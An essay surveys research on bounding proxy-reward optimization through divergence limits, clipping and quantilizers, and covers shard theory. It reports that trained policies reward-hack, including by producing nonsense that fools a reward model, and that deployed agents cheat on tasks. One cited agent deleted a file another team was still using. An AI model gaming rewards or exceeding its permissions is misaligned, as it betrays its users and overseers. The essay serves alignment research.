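If two answers score 4 points and 1 point above the threshold, the density ratio of the better one is 16 times as large at order 1.5, 4 times at order 2, and 1.6 times at order 4. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and all answers above the threshold get the same ratio, which gives the quantilizer again. Extreme scores have limited influence because the ratio grows slowly at high scores, whereas exponential tilting would multiply it by a constant factor for every extra point. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with this effect, but truncation removes low-scoring answers.

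Limiting the Rényi divergence bounds how far the average proxy reward can rise when the reward's tail shrinks like exp(−x^θ). The bound grows roughly as the divergence raised to the power 1/θ, so it grows as the square of the divergence when θ = 0.5. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n at every order, so the reward gain grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).

These results rule out an unlimited rise in proxy reward, but the bounds are too loose to set a budget with. For a reward whose tail is exactly exp(−√x), an order-2 limit of 4.6 nats gives a bound of more than 3,000 points, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives about 44. The theorems also don't cover power laws, and they bound only proxy reward. A policy can keep its proxy reward finite and still be no better than the reference, as happened with best-of-n in the simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

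In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold reward. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each standardized score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off under penalties of orders 2 to 10. The paper reports the results as curves, without a table of final scores.

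A serious weakness of the comparison is that every run used the same coefficient, β = 1. Rényi divergence rises with its order, so the higher-order runs also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might have avoided the collapse too. A second set of runs added heavy-tailed noise to the proxy instead and produced stable curves, but it used only orders 2 and above, so it provides no comparison with KL.

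In a further experiment, the heavy tail came from an attack. The policy learned to produce token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, even when they were nonsense. The reward model received the token IDs directly, without the prompt. Under KL, this model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose together and leveled off. This setting is closer to real reward hacking, but β was again always 1. The second reward model also received only the answer, so its score couldn't reflect whether the answer fit the question.

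### Bounded rewards

Raising scores to a power leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n would have picked the same answers either way. The collapse under KL therefore came from the size of the top scores, and clipping the scores is a more direct remedy.

If the developer replaces every score above c with c, all answers that scored at least c tie. Exponential tilting keeps their relative probabilities, so as λ grows the policy approaches a random draw from the reference policy's answers in that group. If the group makes up a share q of the reference policy's answers, no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however large λ is. With large λ, clipping at the 99th percentile therefore approximates a quantilizer with q = 1%. Reinforcement learning doesn't preserve relative probabilities among tied answers, so clipping removes its incentive to seek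 scores above c but doesn't limit how much likelier an answer can become.

The first drawback is that the policy gains no reward by improving beyond c. A single value of c may also be too low for easy prompts, where most answers may already exceed it, and too high for hard ones, where perhaps none do. Setting c at a percentile for each prompt avoids this but requires extra samples.

Clipping low scores is more dangerous, as the earlier example of a trading agent suggests. Suppose the agent's losses are clipped at 100 points, and it considers a trade that gains 100 points with 60% probability and otherwise loses 1,000. The trade loses 340 points on average, but its average clipped score is a gain of 20, so it looks worth making. Clipping only high scores avoids this problem and still removes the extreme overestimates that drive catastrophic Goodhart.

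Neither kind of clip corrects errors in the ordinary range of rewards. If a reward model adds a one-point bonus for length, the bonus remains after clipping, except when both answers being compared have rewards above c.

### Limiting the states an agent visits

For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in behavior can lead to very different situations. Suppose a delivery robot passes a junction early in the day, where its reference policy turns into a building site 1% of the time and then stays there for the rest of the day. Raising that probability to 50% adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence at the junction. This averages 0.0016 nats per decision over 1,000 decisions, so a per-action limit would barely constrain it. Yet the share of time spent on the building site rises from about 1% to about 50%, a χ² divergence of about 24. A limit on divergence in the distribution of visited states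 would constrain that change directly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a limit of this kind. They define reward hacking through correlation: the proxy correlates with true reward on the states and actions the reference policy produces, but optimizing it makes true reward worse than under the reference policy. Their analysis limits the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The core inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above. If ρ is the correlation under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations, then

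true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

If χ² is 1 and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of 0.52, but only 0.07 if the correlation is 0.5. At χ² = 99, a much larger movement, a Gaussian proxy can gain at most 2.75, and a true gain is guaranteed only if the correlation exceeds 0.96. In experiments in four settings, including RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² limits on occupancy prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

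The main difficulty is measurement. A policy's action probabilities are available directly, but how often it will reach a given state has to be estimated. One approach is to train a classifier to tell the two policies' states apart and infer the density ratio from its output. The estimate is worst in states the reference policy rarely visits, which are the ones that matter most. The developer also has to decide what counts as a state. If the description includes the exact time and every sensor reading, almost every state is new and the divergence is enormous, but if it omits whether a person is standing nearby, the limit does not protect that person.

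For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the choice makes no difference, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it receives.

### Faults in the reference policy

Every limit so far compares the new policy with a reference, so its guarantee is only as good as that reference. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizing depends strongly on the choice of distribution. If the disaster in the first example occurred in one in 1,000 of the reference's outputs instead of one in a million, a limit of 4.6 nats would allow its probability to reach 75% under KL, 32% at order 2, and 10% with a density-ratio cap.

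Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this problem is likely to arise when the reference policy is itself a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A careful predictor stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations and gives some probability to acts the person would never take, because its data don't rule them out. An optimizer can exploit that uncertainty.

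A policy can behave badly for a whole episode and still have a small KL divergence from the predictor. Suppose the predictor is a weighted mixture of possible models of the person, and a bad model has a weight of one in 1,000. A policy that follows the bad model throughout an episode has a divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the mixture, however long the episode lasts. The first few bad acts are improbable under the mixture, but they are also evidence for the bad model. The bad model's weight therefore rises, and later bad acts add almost nothing to the divergence. The 300 nats calculated earlier for a long agent episode is more than 40 times this bound.

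Cohen and colleagues support the argument with algorithmic information theory and an experiment in which they fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning. They thought the models of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly, but took the results as evidence that it could matter in practice.

One reply is that a reference policy already in use has a track record. If a chatbot has caused little harm over millions of conversations, a quantilizer with q = 10% can cause at most ten times as much harm in similar conversations. But to be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million outputs, a developer needs about 3 million outputs without one. The track record is also weak evidence about new situations, which are the ones that concern Cohen and colleagues.

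A stricter measure also helps because it limits how much the policy can amplify the reference policy's faults. In the mixture example, capping the density ratio of whole episodes at 100 would limit the probability of the bad model's behavior to about 10%, if no other model behaved that way. Capping the ratio for each action separately would not impose this limit, because the allowed increases multiply across steps.

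Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead, on the principle "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their cautious imitator essentially gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, so it never takes an act that one of those models rules out. The proposal is theoretical, because it requires keeping track of many complete models of a person. It would also make the agent less useful. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It would ask most often in unfamiliar situations.

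## Planning and long-running agents under limited optimization

The upper bounds for single answers also apply to agents, because one can treat everything an agent does and observes in an episode as one long output. A limit on the divergence between whole episodes then limits average true reward. A limit on the divergence of each action is much weaker, because the divergence adds up over the steps. Acting over time also creates problems that single answers don't have. An agent has limited time, so doing more of one thing means doing less of another, and an agent that replans at every step may never carry out the plan that scored well.

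### When gains come at the expense of something else

Suppose a coding agent divides its time among idling, fixing bugs and reformatting code. The true rewards for an hour of each are 0, 3 and 1, but the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3. The agent starts by dividing its time equally, then keeps changing the split in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | Idling | Fixing bugs | Reformatting | Proxy reward | True reward |
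|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Idling reaches zero | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

True reward rises as long as the agent is replacing idling with work. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing bug fixing with reformatting, so true reward falls. None of the scores is extreme, and the proxy is equally wrong throughout.

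Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, introduced in the previous section. Average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, and the achievable measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like the triangle of possible time shares in the example. They compare two reward functions by the angle between them, after removing differences that no policy could affect. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is below 90° and the starting policy lies inside the polytope, the steepest path for the proxy raises true reward at first. The path turns whenever it reaches a side, and true reward may start to fall after any turn.

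An agent can use diminishing returns on the proxy to decide when to stop. It divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved, then compares this rate with the fastest rate possible if no boundary were in the way. The ratio of the two rates is cos φ, where φ is the angle between the path and the proxy direction. If the true reward direction may differ from the proxy direction by up to θ, the agent should stop when the ratio drops below sin θ, because φ + θ then exceeds 90° and the next stretch could lower true reward.

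In the example, the two reward functions are 60° apart, so the threshold is 0.87. The ratio is 1 until idling reaches zero and 0.33 afterwards, so the rule stops the agent at the peak. A developer who believed the angle was at most 15° would use a threshold of 0.26, and the agent would end up reformatting code all day. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may give no protection if θ is too small. If θ is too large, the rule is safe but stops the agent early.

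They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, though this figure depends on how they generated the rewards and isn't an estimate for real agents. The declines were less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards. The rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Outside small simulations, a developer would also have to estimate θ and the occupancy measure.

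### Robot planners with learned rewards

Bakshi and Bose, whose stopping rule for planners appeared in the previous section, measured what happens when a robot searches for plans that a learned reward model scores highly. At each step, their planner draws 256 sequences of 20 actions by varying what a policy trained to imitate earlier behavior would do. The reward model scores each sequence, and the planner averages them, weighting higher scores exponentially more. It carries out the first action of the average, then repeats the process. A temperature setting controls how hard it searches. The planner predicts the effects of its actions with the true simulator, so errors in predicting motion don't affect the results.

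The tasks included controlling two simulated walking robots, with 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons for each, and using a robot arm to open a drawer or slide a plate. The table gives the average true return, where true return is the total true reward in an episode.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
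| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In every row, hard search with the learned reward did worse than both gentle search and the imitation policy alone. With the human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it every time. The hopper did poorly even with the true reward, because it often fell over after the 20 steps that a plan covers. On another task, opening a window, harder search helped with every amount of training data tested.

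The results partly match those for language models. Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed ad − bd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Gao and colleagues found the same form for best-of-n. On the walking tasks, return peaked at about 1.0 and 1.4 nats per decision, in episodes of up to 200 decisions. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, return fell from the start, so even moderate optimization can be worse than leaving the policy alone.

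High accuracy on held-out comparisons did not mean that a model scored the planner's candidate plans well. The drawer model trained on 500 labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but among the candidate plans its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. The model trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, and gave the worst results. The person labeling had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to judge. When all 300 pairs were instead labeled by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so its model needs training on the comparisons that people find hardest to judge.

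Replanning caused another kind of failure. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the reward model's score for the whole episode rose as true return fell, which is ordinary overoptimization. On the plate task, and with human labels, the reward model's score fell too. The researchers think the planner was pursuing plans that looked good when it chose them but no longer did when it replanned. On the plate task, the choices at individual steps still improved true return measured over the 20-step plan. The loss came from effects that the plan was too short to capture.

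When given the true size of the reward model's errors, the stopping rule didn't lower expected true return at any of the 2,042 decisions tested. Hard search gained more on average in most settings, but at its worst decision it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations, and a long-running agent has many chances to meet such a decision. The stopping rule's guarantee covers only the choice among plans at each step, so a whole episode can still go badly.

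In practice, the error size is estimated from the 100 ranked pairs mentioned earlier. If the reward model orders a share c of the pairs correctly, the estimated correlation with true return is sin(π(c − ½)). A share of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71, and 50% gives zero, in which case the planner doesn't search. When the person who had labeled the training data also ranked the plans, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in every run.

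Collecting labels on the planner's own behavior helped most. When half of the 500 labels came from an earlier planner's episodes, hard search on the drawer task scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five reward models raised the score to 975, better than the imitation policy. The experiments used small networks in simulation, most settings had only 10 runs, and two people provided the human labels for the arm tasks.

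### How much information a safe objective needs

A more capable agent can search far more widely than this planner. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward depends only on the outcome and lies between −1 and 1.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a random policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from a capable agent whose objective was chosen without that information. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange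 the world to suit that objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines. This definition is broad, since a threshold just below V₀ would count an agent slightly worse than useless as catastrophic.

The main theorem gives the least information about true reward that a fixed proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

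Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the largest of these probabilities. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true reward in that case.

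A toy case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the two properties are independent. This is like sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group it will be, so for the agent's choice to be safe 90% of the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about 90% of the groups. This takes at least 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits (about a megabyte) in total. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons, unless the information came from somewhere else.

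Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a real coding agent. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts the bits needed to point to any safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. D reaches a terabyte only if at most about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe. If most of an outcome's details don't matter to anyone, safe outcomes are much more common than that.

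The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other, even a similar one. Real reward models generalize, so the researchers also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. The bound then depends on how often an agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they are right, a is still one in a million in the toy case. But if each group contained a million outcomes that were attainable independently, an agent could reach 63% of the groups, and 1/a would fall from a million to 1.6.

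The assumption of identical distributions is also strong. It means that, before the designer communicates anything, leaving the world as it is seems no more likely to be good than any other outcome. But people usually know that the present situation is tolerable. An objective that ranked "change nothing" first would be safe and take little information to state, although an agent with that objective would be useless. The theorem is therefore a better argument against ambitious fixed objectives than against fixed objectives in general. It doesn't cover objectives that the designer keeps correcting as the agent acts, which is one of the remedies the researchers suggest.

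### Some optimization can help, but how much?

The other remedy is to limit the agent. It maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, which is exponential tilting applied to policies. The researchers also show that for any limit on information, however small, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the expected true reward is higher than V₀, a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. The only other condition is that the best uninformed policies aren't always equally good in the actual environment.

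The proof defines the proxy as η times the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise for each outcome. Making η small enough keeps the information below any given limit. As λ increases from 0, expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ raises expected true reward.

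The theorem therefore shows that a good value of λ exists for one convenient proxy, which nobody could construct without already having the true reward. It doesn't apply to every proxy a developer might have, and it gives no way to find that value. The range of helpful values can also be extremely narrow.

For example, suppose 99% of an agent's possible policies lead to the same harmless outcome, with a true reward of 0.5, and the other 1% lead to billions of different outcomes with a true reward of 0. A random policy has an average true reward of 0.495. With the proxy from the proof and η = 0.01, optimization helps only while λ is below about 0.005, and the largest gain is about 0.00000003. At λ = 3, average true reward is 0.26, and at λ = 4 it is 0.11. With η = 1, optimization helps up to a λ of about 0.5, but the largest gain is only 0.0003.

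True reward collapses even though the noise has light tails and is independent across outcomes, because the harmless outcome gets only one draw of the noise while the bad outcomes get billions, some of which are very high. This resembles the earlier best-of-n result, where selection eventually hurts if errors vary most among the worst outputs.

Goldilocks' Law supports the idea that a little optimization can be better than none, even with a poor proxy. But a safe amount may still be too little to be useful, and the objection that hard tasks need strong optimization remains open.

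### Cheating by current agents

These theorems concern agents that explicitly maximize an objective. Most deployed models have fixed weights after training and don't explicitly maximize anything, though they can still exploit flaws in their tasks. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the lowest cheating rate was 0.8% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's models also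 differed from one another, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

We can't tell from these rates how far training moved each policy. Reaching 62.8% takes as little as 0.03 nats if the model already cheated in half of its runs before reinforcement learning, but at least 8.0 nats if it cheated once in a million runs. Training may also have moved a policy far while leaving its cheating rate low, either by changing it in other ways or by teaching it not to cheat.

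Cheating also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one, although the models' weights were the same. But stricter instructions increased cheating in four of the models.

The UK AI Security Institute found no relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, according to CyberScoop, and its researchers think training and alignment methods are responsible. A developer could find out what a particular training run contributed by testing the models from before and after it on the same scenarios with the same prompts. The two cheating rates would give a lower bound on the divergence between the two models on those tasks.

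## Agents with many context-dependent values

Most of the results so far describe an agent by the score it optimizes, but shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes an agent by the many separate influences on its decisions. Each influence, or shard, grew out of past rewards and is active only in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and creates a friendship shard. Turner applies the same account to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. However, the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no general procedure for finding shards in a neural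 network.

Language models seem to have preferences that vary with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing their own shutdown, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other varied 2.5-fold. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or a Reddit post. This is evidence of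 context-dependence but not of shards, since a model may just be matching what readers of a school essay expect.

### Why Turner thinks values need not be robust

Goodhart's law concerns a proxy that something optimizes. An agent that searches all the plans it can imagine for the one with the highest score will tend to find the score's largest errors, so the score has to be accurate on every imaginable plan. Turner agrees that nobody can build such a score, but he argues that an agent's values are not such a score, because they guide the agent's decisions and nothing searches for ways to maximize them.

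He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, which gives him a reason to look for any plan that would fool her. The other child wants to work hard, so fooling her gets him nothing he wants. His interest in hard work determines which plans he thinks of and which he drops. His idea of hard work may be vague, or wrong in strange situations, but he has no reason to look for those situations.

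On this view, a value is a large collection of small influences and can lose some of them without much harm. Someone who likes candy notices it in shops and thinks of buying it when hungry, among other habits. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still like candy and wouldn't start trying to exploit its absence.

Turner also expects agents that can think about their own thinking to protect their values. A man who knows that he becomes abusive at a particular vacation home can avoid going there. Similarly, an AI that wants diamonds can predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgment would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids that search. Turner accepts that comparing several plans still favors overrated ones, but expects the errors to be modest for an agent that considers ordinary plans.

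Theory supports part of this. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that predict the effects of their actions, considers N plans that are about equally good in reality. If the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top-scoring plan is overrated by about σ√(2 ln N). That is 1.8σ for five plans and 5.3σ for a million, so considering 200,000 times as many plans only about triples the overrating. Searches that start from demonstrated behavior also tend to stay where scoring errors are smaller.

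### Something still selects the plans

Turner's own sketch of a diamond-seeking planner includes a search, though it is local and far from exhaustive. The planner generates five changes to its current plan, predicts the consequences of each, and adopts the first one that the diamond shard rates as an improvement. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

An agent that adopts the first change that looks like an improvement can still overrate it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a single harmful change that an agent measures with noise. If the change makes things one point worse and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain about half a point on average. If one proposed change in ten gains a point and the other nine lose one, an agent that adopts every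 apparent improvement loses an average of about a quarter of a point per adopted change. In this example, the agent avoids an average loss only if at least 16% of proposed changes are good.

Even an agent with exactly the right values would have a Goodhart problem if it chose plans by their predicted consequences, because its predictions can be wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. On one task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28% after 60, although the planner scored the later plans much higher. On two other tasks, success fell by 3 or 4 percentage points.

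Staying with familiar actions may not be enough either. On one of the tasks, only 3% of the planner's actions lay outside the range of its training data, and forcing every action into that range left the share of adversarial plans unchanged at 16%. These adversarial plans combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Turner's argument suggests that a reflective agent could learn to stop after 11 rounds, but this would work only if the agent can tell when its judgment is failing. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), small language models did worse when they picked the best of eight of their own answers than when the most common answer was used. The gap shrank as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so it may be small or absent in much stronger models.

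Part of the dispute is about terminology. Turner says that a difference between an AI's values and people's values is not an error in the AI's values, and he prefers not to call the result Goodhart's law. The name doesn't affect the formal bounds, because a density-ratio cap limits harm from any policy, whether or not the agent maximizes a score.

### Training selects the values

A chatbot trained with RLHF doesn't have to search for high-scoring answers when it writes, and it usually has no access to the reward model. Gold reward still fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, because training had already optimized the network against the reward model. If raters favor long answers, training strengthens the parts of the network that make answers long. The chatbot then has something like a length shard, and it gives people padded answers even though nothing in it maximizes a length score.

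*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, like Turner, that a trained model need not optimize its training objective. It adds that developers also can't specify exactly what they want, and that these two gaps together separate the model's behavior from their intentions, which is enough for a Goodhart failure.

Turner's position still has an advantage here. He thinks of reward as something that shapes values during training, so the reward only has to produce roughly the right values and doesn't have to withstand a search by the finished agent. Only the flaws that training runs into matter, although longer or more varied training runs into more of them.

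Moderation that comes from instructions instead of training may not last. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, had agents pursue an instrumental goal before returning to their original one. All but one drifted substantially from the original goal, and drift increased with the length of the instrumental phase. But their trained tendency to be helpful, harmless and honest kept influencing them. A developer may therefore have to choose between instructed moderation, which can fade, and trained moderation, which inherits the flaws of the reward.

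### Reflection may turn many values into one

Someone with an aversion to spiders might agree to sleep in an abandoned house for a bet because he didn't think of spiders when planning. If he knows he dislikes spiders, he can check every plan for them, including plans unlike any he has made before. Critics of shard theory argue that capable agents will therefore turn their habits into explicit goals, and eventually combine those goals into one consistent objective. The agent could then search for plans that maximize it, and the original Goodhart problem would return.

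Turner accepts that many agents with context-dependent values would come to resemble maximizers of a single objective. He expects them to reject any objective whose foreseeable results conflict with their existing values, so an agent that cared about dogs and diamonds wouldn't choose to fill the universe with crude copies of both. Critics reply that the agent could choose the wrong objective by mistake, or choose one that fits its own values but not people's. They add that competition could push it to become a maximizer before it is ready. Defenders of shard theory point out that children who value kindness rarely grow up to abandon it for an abstract ideology.

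Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how consistent current models' preferences are in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Models met this standard in 59.5% of cases on average, although they put the versions themselves in the right order 97% of the time. The standard is strict, because a single small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure.

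Reasoning before answering raised consistency from 41% to 59% in GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 58% in its smallest version, but lowered it from 80% to 71% in GLM-4.5. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. These results give some support to the idea that reflection unifies preferences, but none to the idea that capability alone does. The models reasoned briefly about single choices, which is very different from an agent revising its own values over months.

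### What value fragility assumes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that human value is fragile, meaning that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a future with almost nothing of worth. He associates the idea with MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and thinks the best formal argument for it is extremal Goodhart. In this argument, two sets of values may agree about ordinary outcomes, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space where they no longer agree. The outcome that is best by the slightly wrong values is then no better by the true ones than a random outcome, which is worthless when the search covers every possible arrangement of matter.

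Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. The theorems above answer part of that question. True reward falls back to its average when errors are independent of it and have much heavier tails than it does. It keeps rising when errors are independent and Gaussian, and it can end up far below average when errors are largest on bad outcomes. How bad the average is depends on what the agent is searching, and for a chatbot choosing among its ordinary answers, it would be disappointing but not catastrophic.

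The argument also applies to people. Carlsmith points out that it applies however small the difference between two sets of values, so it implies that most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. If that is wrong, whatever makes it wrong might also make some differences between human and AI values less harmful. The argument depends on intense optimization, and Turner in effect claims that agents with many values won't optimize that hard. It's unclear how much optimization it would take to make values as close as two slightly different ideas of honesty diverge.

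### Missing values and misweighted values

A simple model suggests that leaving a value out does much more damage than giving it the wrong weight. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a world whose true value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources limit the possible combinations to those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. If both start at 3 and an agent maximizes only happiness, happiness rises to 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

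Neth proves a more general result. Suppose the proxy ignores some feature that is above its minimum today, and that reducing this feature to its minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Then optimizing the proxy completely is worse than doing nothing. The condition is plausible for any feature that people would refuse to give up entirely.

Suppose instead that the agent values both happiness and beauty but gives happiness 2.5 times as much weight, about the median variation between contexts that Trhlik and colleagues measured. Even a perfect maximizer then reaches a total of 6.35 out of a possible 6.64. Turner's claim that values need not be exact holds up well here, but this result depends on each extra unit of happiness requiring twice as many resources as the last. If that requirement didn't rise, any extra weight on happiness would make the agent give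 up beauty entirely.

Large errors in weight have the same effect as missing values. Once happiness has 19 times the weight of beauty, the agent lets beauty fall to zero. Trhlik and colleagues found that, averaged across models, the relative value of the two outcomes shifted by more than about 38-fold between contexts for the most variable 5% of outcome pairs. Some of these large shifts probably arise because a model values one of the outcomes at close to zero.

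Context-dependence is a further problem because a value has no effect on an agent's behavior in contexts that don't activate it. For example, a coding agent that protects other people's files only when its instructions mention them will act in all other tasks as if it lacked that value.

Neth also discusses a moderate strategy called chill optimization, which means optimizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then looking for a better one. It requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving. But true value might fall from the first step, and the strategy depends on an AI system letting people stop it.

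### What would protect a moderate agent

Three conditions would do much to limit Goodhart effects in an agent that optimizes only moderately. Shard theory gives some reason to expect two of these conditions.

| Condition | What it achieves | What shard theory provides |
|---|---|---|
| Choices have a low density ratio to behavior that people understand well | Limits how much likelier any harm becomes | A reason to expect familiar plans, but no limit |
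| Errors have light tails and aren't strongly tied to true reward | Lets harder selection keep improving results | Nothing directly |
| Situations that trigger bad choices are rare, and nobody seeks them out | Keeps faulty values from mattering much | A reason for the agent to avoid triggers it recognizes |

The density-ratio condition limits expected harm by itself, as it does for a quantilizer. Shards formed from past behavior may well keep an agent close to that behavior, but shard theory gives no numerical bound on how close. The condition also limits what the agent can achieve, because capping the density ratio restricts rare successes as much as rare harms.

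Shard theory doesn't predict how large errors get or which plans have the largest ones. Having many values could help, since a plan that exploits an error in one value may still conflict with another. This resembles taking the lowest score in an ensemble, which also helps less when the members make the same mistakes. In shard theory, an agent's values generally rely on one shared model of the world. If a coding agent wrongly predicts that a folder contains only temporary files, then neither its concern for users' data nor its respect for instructions will stop it from deleting the folder.

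Turner's argument is stronger for triggers. An agent that knows when its values misfire has a reason to avoid those situations, as long as the values active when it decides oppose what would happen there. But his argument covers only the agent's own search. People who try to make a chatbot misbehave also search for triggers, and they may try thousands of prompts. Rarity is also less reassuring for an agent that runs for a long time. A trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of coming up at each decision has a 63% chance of coming up at least once in a million decisions.

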